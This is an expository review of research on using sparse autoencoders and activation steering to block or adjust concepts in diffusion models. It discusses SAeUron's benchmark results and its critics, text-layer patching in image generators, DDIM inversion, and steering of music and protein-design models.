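The feature for fur activates as strongly on cat images as the feature for pointed ears, but it scores zero because it activates just as strongly on images of other animals. Blocking it would damage those images too. SAeUron discards features that activate almost never or nearly everywhere, then selects only those with the highest scores.

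When someone then uses the generator, SAeUron intercepts the activations at every denoising step, encodes them and changes the selected features:

$$z_i\;\to\;\gamma\,a_i\,z_i\qquad\text{if } z_i>m_i$$

The multiplier $\gamma$ is negative, and $m_i$ is the feature's average over all recorded activations, with and without the concept. The condition leaves barely active features unchanged. In the invented example, a patch showing the tip of an ear might activate the ears feature at 2. With a multiplier of −10, the new value is −10 × 0.30 × 2 = −6. The decoder then turns the features back into an activation. The SAE's reconstruction misses 18 to 20% of the variation in the activations, so SAeUron adds the missing part back unchanged before passing the result to the next block.

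SAeUron needs negative multipliers to remove objects reliably. When Cywiński and Deja set the selected features to zero in tests on cats, dogs and towers, the object disappeared from less than 9% of images, even with 30 features switched off. With strongly negative multipliers, the figure reached 97%. The method therefore pushes the activation away from the concept, rather than just deleting the selected features from the sum.

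One feature and a multiplier of −1 were enough to remove every style. Objects needed individual tuning: the number of features ranged from one (cats) to 30 (trees and waterfalls), and the multipliers from −5 to −30.

Users can inspect the features SAeUron is about to block. The features it selected for dogs respond to ears or paws, and the style features respond to the background but not to the object in front of it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, described the rabbit features as responding to faces and ears.

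### The UnlearnCanvas test

UnlearnCanvas is a benchmark of 20 objects, each in 50 artistic styles. It comes with a version of Stable Diffusion that can draw all the combinations and with classifiers that judge the results. Researchers remove one concept at a time and measure three things:

- Unlearning accuracy is the share of images, from prompts that name the removed concept, in which the classifier does not recognise it.
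- In-domain retain accuracy is the share of correctly recognised images for other concepts of the same kind, such as the remaining 19 objects after the removal of cats.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy is the same for the other kind, such as the styles after the removal of an object.

In the version published at the ICML conference, SAeUron scored 95.8%, 99.1% and 99.4% on styles, averaging 98.1%. The next best method, which fine-tunes the model's weights, averaged 91.2%. On objects, SAeUron scored 78.8%, 95.5% and 95.6%, averaging 90.0%. SalUn, which retrains only the weights that matter most for the concept, averaged 94.3% on objects. Across styles and objects together, SAeUron had the highest average, 94.0%, compared with 92.4% for SalUn.

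Results for individual objects varied widely around the average. SAeUron removed dogs, frogs, jellyfish and sandwiches completely, but the classifier still recognised humans in 91% of images after their removal, statues in 73% and trees in 67%. Removing one animal could also remove others. With cats removed, the classifier recognised none of the dogs and only 3% of the rabbits. With dogs removed, it recognised 4% of the cats. These losses barely affect in-domain retain accuracy because it is an average over 19 objects.

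Cywiński and Deja traced the problem with cats and dogs to a feature for the heads of both animals. Their score selects this feature for either animal during the first ten denoising steps. In later steps, the selected features distinguish cats from dogs. This agrees with Deja's earlier finding that diffusion models determine the coarse properties of an image before the fine ones.

SAeUron has a clear advantage for removing many concepts. Fine-tuning methods produce a new model for each removal, and image quality drops as removals accumulate. SAeUron uses the same sparse autoencoder each time and takes up 0.2 GB, compared with about 4 GB for a fine-tuned model. In one test, Cywiński and Deja blocked 49 of the 50 styles at once. Unlearning accuracy was 99.3%, and the model could still draw the remaining style in 96.7% of cases.

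They also tested SAeUron on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector found 743 exposed body parts in the images from unmodified Stable Diffusion and 18 in those made with SAeUron, fewer than with any other method they compared. At least for styles and nudity, SAeUron is also better than earlier methods at resisting adversarial prompts, which are worded to bring back a removed concept.

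SAeUron was less effective against abstract concepts such as hate and harassment. Across all categories of inappropriate content, it lowered the share of such images only from 46.9% to 44.6%. Cywiński and Deja explain that SAeUron's features correspond to visible things, such as whiskers, and that no such feature corresponds to harassment.

The method is also weaker on concepts that the SAE never saw in training. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on half of the styles, unlearning accuracy was 99.8% for those and 51% for the other half. Generation takes 1.9% longer with the method. Cywiński and Deja could also add styles to images by strengthening the matching features while the model generated from an empty prompt. They warn that someone could misuse the method to promote harmful content instead of blocking it.

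### Whether blocking is unlearning

SAeUron does not unlearn concepts in the strict sense, because it leaves Stable Diffusion's weights unchanged and removing the SAE restores the original model. Cywiński and Deja acknowledge that the method is therefore useful only where people cannot access the model directly, for example when a company runs it on its own servers. Anyone could remove the SAE from an openly released model.

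Unlearning in the strict sense requires a model to behave as if it had never been trained on the unwanted data. This matters to an artist who wants a company to delete the influence of her pictures, and blocking a concept without changing the model's weights cannot achieve it.

Cywiński and Deja have a precedent for using the word "unlearning". They trace the method to Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, who introduced machine unlearning in 2015. As they describe it, Cao and Yang rewrote a model as a sum of independent parts so that one could block some of them, and an SAE provides such a sum. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) also use the term broadly. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, they count run-time blocking as unlearning and define success by what the model generates.

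Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either, because fine-tuned models often just mask a concept, which can then return. According to an abstract on Mila's *Zhuan Shi* page, which describes an audit method by Lu Wei and others, a concept's absence from a model's images does not prove its removal from the model. The audit tests whether changing the activations can bring the concept back. SAeUron hardly needs this test, since it leaves the concept in the weights. "Blocking" is therefore a more accurate word than "removal" for what SAeUron does, although the difference may hardly matter to a company that controls access to its model.

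SAeUron also falls short of the unlearning that the grant describes, because it needs prompts that name the concept. A simulator's false outputs have no such name, so someone would first have to find out what those outputs have in common.

### Split features and damaged images

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues in Turin made the most direct criticism of SAeUron in *SAEmnesia* (2026). They argue that an SAE trained without labels tends to spread one concept over several features. Removing the concept then requires searching for the right combination of features, which may also serve other concepts. SAeUron's own settings fit this description, as most objects needed several features.

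SAEmnesia takes a normally trained SAE and continues training it with labels from the prompts. An added loss term makes one chosen feature activate whenever its concept is present. For flowers, the highest feature score rose from 0.017 to 0.040. After nine objects were removed in sequence, SAEmnesia reached an unlearning accuracy of 92.4%, against 64% for SAeUron, and preserved more of the other concepts (60.9% against 48.4%).

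Cassano and colleagues also report that tuning their method takes seven trials per concept, compared with 210 for SAeUron. They get 210 by assuming that SAeUron's tuning tests every feature count from 1 to 30 with each of seven multipliers. But Cywiński and Deja selected only ten different feature counts across the 20 objects, which suggests a coarser search and a smaller reduction in trials.

Their main comparison needs a similar correction. SAEmnesia averages 91.5% on objects, against 82.3% for SAeUron when they ran its released code and SAEs. That run removed objects more often than the ICML version but did more damage to everything else. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which introduces a rival method, SAEParate, reports 88.6% for an SAeUron retrained for longer, much closer to the ICML figure. SAEmnesia's lead over the ICML figure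 is only 1.6 points.

The table shows results on objects, in per cent. The last column gives the share of images with visible defects after unlearning.

| Method | Unlearning | In-domain | Cross-domain | Average | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 | – |
| SAeUron, ICML version | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 90.0 | – |
| SAeUron, run in Turin | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 82.3 | 57.0 |
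| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 49.8 |
| SAEParate | 95.2 | 95.9 | 94.3 | 95.1 | – |
| Guided SAE with patch replacement | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 95.3 | 22.5 |

SAeUron thus no longer leads among SAE methods on objects. SAEParate also edges past it on styles, with 99.1% against 98.1%.

The figures for defects come from a second paper by the Turin group, *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), which found that SAE features are good at locating a concept in an image but bad at removing it. An AI judge found grey blobs and similar defects in 57% of SAeUron's images (98% for birds) and in 2% of those from the unmodified generator. The judge probably undercounted defects. In a sample of SAEmnesia's images, it found them in 39.5%, while a majority of the human annotators saw them in 90.7%.

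The cause is the negative multiplier. With a typical setting, 28% of the values in SAeUron's activations fell outside the range that the diffusion model normally produces, so the later layers received input unlike anything from their training. UnlearnCanvas does not penalise this, because it counts the removal as a success if the classifier detects no cat, even when the picture is ruined.

Cassano and colleagues therefore use the SAE only to find the patches that contain the object. They then replace the activations in those patches with activations from elsewhere in the same image. For SAeUron, this cut the share of defective images from 57% to 16% and raised its average from 82.3% to 84.4%. The best result in the table comes from the same replacement with a different SAE, also trained with labels.

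Wang and colleagues compared 13 unlearning methods on prompts for five objects. SAeUron had the lowest unlearning accuracy, 78.4%. The object it was meant to remove also appeared in 27.6% of images from prompts that only hinted at it, such as a jockey at a racetrack when the object was a horse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAeUron because its released SAE does not cover castles. Its average covers only the four animals, while most other methods' averages also include the castle, which was easier to unlearn.

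They also proved that some damage is unavoidable when concepts overlap inside the model:

$$\gamma\;\geq\;\kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the share of the removed concept's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the concept still appears. The constant $L$ limits how quickly that probability can change as the activations move, and $\gamma$ measures how far the removal shifts the activations of other concepts (unrelated to SAeUron's multiplier). When $\kappa$ is above zero, removal and preservation cannot both be perfect. This result assumes that small changes in activations have limited effects on the image. Wang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ at 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles.

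This helps explain why SAeUron had such difficulty separating cats from dogs, but it does not account for the whole shortfall, because TRUST, a method that fine-tunes only selected neurons, did better. On a scale where the unmodified model scores 100, SAeUron scored 59 for preserving related concepts and TRUST scored 76. TRUST also removed more of the target objects (94%).

Nearly all of these tests use early versions of Stable Diffusion. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) includes SAeUron as a baseline on the newer SDXL-Turbo, which still uses a U-Net, but many recent generators use transformers instead. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two transformer models and used single features for steering, or changing a model's activations while it runs to strengthen or weaken a property of the output. They also caution that understanding a feature does not show that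 it can control the image. In one of their examples, doubling the steering strength nearly doubled the changes to the rest of the picture without bringing the target any closer to the request.

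## Locating and steering concepts in images, music and proteins

Cywiński and Deja chose where to attach SAeUron's autoencoders by disabling blocks of Stable Diffusion. Around the same time, Deja's group began to study this kind of search as a separate topic. Knowing where a model handles a concept lets researchers adjust the concept by degrees as well as block it. Łukasz Staniszewski, who works with Deja at the university and the IDEAS Research Institute, led most of this research.

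### Text inside images

Early versions of Stable Diffusion often garbled the words on signs and book covers. Newer generators render words more reliably. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that determine which words appear. The two lead authors did the work at CISPA, a German research centre for information security.

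They searched the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the image. In such a layer, each patch of the image has a vector called a query, and each word of the prompt has two, a key and a value. The better a patch's query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value the patch receives:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns the matches into shares that add up to 1. In the simplest designs, the keys and values come only from the prompt. Replacing them in one layer therefore gives that layer a different prompt while all the others keep the original. Researchers call this activation patching. One test runs as follows:

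1. Generate an image from the prompt "A sign that says 'LOVE'" and store each layer's keys and values for the text.
2. Generate an image from "A sign that says 'STOP'", but overwrite the text keys and values in one layer with the stored ones.
3. Read the sign with a text-recognition program and measure how closely it matches "LOVE".

Repeating this for every layer identified three of 70 layers in SDXL (a larger relative of Stable Diffusion), one of 22 in DeepFloyd IF and one of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3. These layers contain 0.61%, 0.21% and 0.23% of their models' parameters, respectively. Stable Diffusion 3 is a transformer, so the finding is not limited to U-Nets. The result is least clear for SDXL, where many other layers also had some effect.

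The layers hardly respond to anything else in the prompt. When Staniszewski and colleagues gave them a prompt with both a different word and a different scene, the word in the image changed but the scene did not. In SDXL, the image's similarity to the original scene description stayed at 0.72, while its similarity to the new one was 0.44.

This specialisation is useful for training. SDXL was the weakest of the three models at rendering text, so they fine-tuned its three text layers on 74,285 images containing text. The text it produced improved steadily, and its images stayed varied. Fine-tuning all the cross-attention layers worked faster at first, but after about 20 passes through the data the images became much less varied.

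Another use is to keep insults out of images. Safety filters that target visual content do not stop a generator from copying an insult from the prompt onto a sign. The method replaces the insult with a harmless word, but only in the text layers. Across 400 prompts on Stable Diffusion 3, this gave the text in the images an average toxicity score of 0.018, compared with 0.407 when a second prompt listed what to leave out and 0.571 with Safe Diffusion, an existing safety method.

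Rewriting the prompt for the whole model did slightly better still, at 0.015, but it changed more of the picture. Structural similarity to the original image, where 1 means identical, was 0.51 after rewriting and 0.70 after patching. The user never sees the original, but Staniszewski and colleagues argue that changing the whole prompt can also lose the emotion the user wanted to express.

When editing text on simple prompts for Stable Diffusion 3, a modified version of an older method called prompt-to-prompt wrote the new word more accurately than patching did (0.90 against 0.68, where 1 is perfect). However, it altered more of the image and took 118 seconds, compared with 15 for patching.

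### Running a diffusion model backwards

All these edits start from images that the model generated itself, so the starting noise is known. A photograph has no starting noise, so to edit one, people usually estimate the noise from which the model would have generated it. The standard method, DDIM inversion, runs the model backwards and adds the predicted noise at each step instead of subtracting it. In *There and Back Again* (2024), Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja investigated why this does not recover the original noise.

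A single step backwards, from a cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ to a noisier one $x_t$, is:

$$x_t=a_t\,x_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

The noise schedule fixes the numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$, and $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the noise that the model predicts in $x_t$. Calculating $x_t$ with this formula requires a prediction based on $x_t$ itself, so inversion uses the prediction for $x_{t-1}$ instead, assuming that neighbouring steps are nearly the same.

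The resulting error leaves traces of the picture in the noise. In random noise, neighbouring values are unrelated. Staniszewski and colleagues found that the strongest correlations within small patches averaged 0.64 for inverted noise in DeepFloyd IF, compared with 0.05 for random noise. In SDXL the figures were 0.16 and 0.08. The inverted noise varies too little where the picture is smooth, such as in a plain sky. Editing the image with a new prompt then tends to produce another plain background, regardless of the prompt.

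Most of the error in smooth areas builds up in the first 10% of the inversion steps, when the image is still nearly clean. The proposed fix is to add ordinary random noise instead of using the model for the first 4% of steps (two out of 50). This lowered the correlation to 0.05 in DeepFloyd IF and 0.09 in SDXL, almost exactly the level of true noise.

The fix relies on Deja's 2022 finding that a diffusion model uses little of what it has learned in the steps nearest the finished image, so inverting those steps exactly is less important. In SDXL, the fix still raised the average pixel error of the reconstructed image slightly, from 0.03 to 0.04. The error grows as more steps are replaced. In DiT, a transformer trained on ordinary photographs, it rose from 0.05 to 0.07 with 4% of the steps replaced and to 0.12 with 10%.

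### Finding the layers that control music

Musicians often want small adjustments that a prompt cannot express. A user can ask a music generator for a fast rock song, but changing the prompt to make it slightly faster produces a different song. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues address this by steering the model's activations in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (February 2026, later revised).

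They first used activation patching to find out where to steer. They took captions from MusicCaps, a collection of described music clips, and replaced only the words for one concept, for example "violin" with "trumpet". The concepts covered the singer's gender, tempo, mood, six instruments and three genres, with up to 256 pairs of prompts for each. For every pair they generated music from eight random starting points and gave each layer $l$ an impact score for the concept $c$:

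$$I(l,c)=\frac{s_l-s_{\text{without}}}{s_{\text{with}}-s_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between the music and the name of the concept, as measured by a separate model trained on music and text. For $s_{\text{without}}$ every layer receives the trumpet prompt, for $s_{\text{with}}$ every layer receives the violin prompt, and for $s_l$ only layer $l$ receives the violin prompt. In an invented example, the similarity to "violin" is 0.10 without the violin prompt, 0.50 when every layer receives it and 0.30 when only one layer does. That layer scores (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.5, so it alone accounts for half of the effect.

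Staniszewski and colleagues averaged the scores over all concepts and set a threshold of 0.10. In Ace-Step, the strongest of the three music generators they studied, this selected two of 24 cross-attention layers, with scores of 0.49 and 0.29. In Stable Audio Open it selected three of 24. For AudioLDM2 they report seven of 64, layers 45 to 51, but according to their appendix only layers 45, 46 and 51 exceed the threshold.

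The same few layers control instruments, voices, tempo, mood and genre. Staniszewski and colleagues call this a semantic bottleneck and contrast it with image generators, where different kinds of concept mostly depend on different layers. SAeUron, for instance, needed one SAE for objects and another for styles.

### Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to steer is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which other researchers developed for language models. To add piano to a song, one runs the model on $N$ pairs of prompts with and without piano, averages a layer's activations over the length of each clip and takes the difference:

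$$v_c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h^{\,i}_{c}-\bar h^{\,i}_{\tilde c}\right),\qquad h'=h+\alpha\,v_c$$

The vectors $\bar h^{\,i}_{c}$ and $\bar h^{\,i}_{\tilde c}$ are the averaged activations with and without the concept. During generation, the steering vector $v_c$ is added to the layer's output $h$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value weakens the concept.

The SAE version instead trains a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations, finds the features that respond most specifically to piano, and builds the vector by adding up their dictionary entries. A third method, AUSteer, keeps only the numbers in the activation that reliably change in the same direction when the concept is present.

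Staniszewski and colleagues compared these methods on Ace-Step with nine concepts or pairs of concepts, including piano, violin, tempo, mood and jazz against rock. They generated 100 thirty-second tracks at 15 strengths in each direction. Their main score is higher when a method adds much of the concept while changing little else in the track. The table shows this score and the listeners' ratings; higher is better for both.

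| Method | Score, all layers steered | Score, selected layers only | Listeners' rating, selected layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | – | 0.106 | 3.22 |
| CAA | 0.067 | 0.098 | 3.32 |
| AUSteer | 0.073 | 0.090 | 3.24 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.081 | about 0.064 | – |

SAE steering came first, but its lead over CAA is smaller than the standard error of about 0.016. When a different model judged the music, the two scored 0.059 and 0.058. In tests that combined two or three concepts, each won four of nine comparisons, and AUSteer won the other one.

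In the listening study, 32 people gave 1,279 ratings of tracks with changes to piano, female vocals or tempo. For one question, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the edit introduced the concept without breaking the original music. CAA came first and SAE steering third on this question, although the differences were again small.

This is a useful test of SAEs, the tool behind SAeUron. The SAE and CAA worked about equally well for control, but an SAE has to be trained, while CAA needs only averages and a subtraction. The SAE's remaining advantage is that people can inspect its features. The result may not carry over to removing objects from images, but it shows the need to compare SAeUron's results with those of a plain difference vector. Other researchers have used such vectors to remove concepts from images, with a method called CASteer.

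The choice of layers made a bigger difference than the choice of vector. Restricting CAA to the two selected layers raised its score by 46%, and listeners preferred this version in 47% of direct comparisons, against 15% for steering every layer. Steering all the layers except those two had little effect or a negative one. But Concept Sliders, which train small additions to the model's weights, scored 21% lower when restricted to the selected layers. The SAE was tested only on those layers, so the effect of the restriction on its score is unknown.

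### Steering protein structures

*FoldSAE* (2025) applies the same approach to RFdiffusion, a diffusion model that designs proteins. Deja wrote the paper with Paulina Szymczak, Wojciech Zarzecki and Ewa Szczurek, who work in Warsaw and Munich. A protein is a chain of units called residues. Some parts of the chain coil into helices, others stretch into strands, and the way these pack together gives the protein its shape. RFdiffusion generates only the backbone, with three atoms per residue, and another program then chooses the amino acids. Designers normally generate many backbones and discard the unsuitable ones. Steering could make more of the generated backbones suitable.

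To choose where to intervene, Szymczak and colleagues disabled RFdiffusion's blocks one at a time, passing the previous block's output straight to the next. Disabling block main_04 stopped the model from forming helices and caused the largest change in surface exposure, the area of the protein that surrounding liquid can reach. They trained one SAE on this block's activations from 1,200 generated backbones. It captured 99.1% of the variation in the activations, compared with 80 to 82% for SAeUron's autoencoders.

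The SAE is trained without labels for structures such as helices. Szymczak and colleagues therefore generated another 10,000 proteins, labelled every residue and trained simple classifiers to recognise helices and strands from the SAE's features. Given one residue from a helix and one from elsewhere, the helix classifier scores the helix residue higher 94% of the time. The classifiers for high and low surface exposure are less reliable, at 82% and 79%.

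The features that matter most to the helix classifier often matter to the strand classifier too, but with the opposite sign. Szymczak and colleagues selected these and scaled the activation $z_i$ of each:

$$z_i\;\to\;\begin{cases}(1+\lambda)\,z_i & \text{if the feature favours the target}\\(1-\lambda)\,z_i & \text{if it opposes the target}\end{cases}$$

With $\lambda=0.4$ and helices as the target, the method strengthens features for helices by 40% and weakens features against them by 40%. This is much gentler than SAeUron's negative multipliers. The method also does not change a residue where the classifier already detects the target. Like SAeUron, it corrects for the SAE's reconstruction error.

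The share of helices or strands, whichever was the target, rose steadily with $\lambda$. The same SAE could also control surface exposure, but it was better at increasing exposure than decreasing it. RFdiffusion's proteins are already compact, which leaves less room to reduce their exposure.

To check quality, Szymczak and colleagues compared the steered backbones with reference proteins that had a similar balance of helices and strands. The results stayed close to those without steering up to a strength of about 0.4 in either direction. Beyond that, the share of successful designs fell and some structures collapsed. The safe range was narrower for surface exposure. All the checks were done by computer, and the exposure figures are approximate because a backbone lacks the side chains that cover much of a real protein's surface.

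### The Lipski Prize and its claims

In October 2026, Deja received the only distinction in that year's Witold Lipski Prize, which is co-organised by IDEAS, where he works. The two main prizes, worth 25,000 złoty each, went to Hubert Baniecki, who works on explaining AI models, and Michał Nauman, who works on reinforcement learning. The Polish science news service Nauka w Polsce reported in *Badacze sztucznej inteligencji laureatami 22. edycji Nagrody im. Witolda Lipskiego* (2026) that Deja proved that knowledge in generative models is surprisingly well ordered, and that his team can adjust models without expensive retraining or loss of quality, including when designing proteins.

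The papers support the first claim in part. It is surprising that one layer of 24 largely determines the words in an image, or that two layers control most of what a prompt specifies about a piece of music. But patching shows where a concept from the prompt enters the generation process, and the model may store information about the concept elsewhere. Staniszewski and colleagues did not examine the other types of layer in the music models. Even when a few layers control a concept, the features within them may not match concepts one to one. SAeUron needed up to 30 features for a single object, and one of its features responded to both cats and dogs.

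The claim about retraining is largely accurate. Steering leaves the generator's weights unchanged, although the SAE itself needs training.

The claim about quality is too strong. In the music experiments, average audio quality hardly differed between methods, but Staniszewski and colleagues had limited the steering strength in advance. They warn that stronger steering can push activations outside the range the model learned from and make the music worse. The same problem caused the grey blobs in SAeUron's images. For proteins, the announcement's example, steering preserves quality only when it is moderate.
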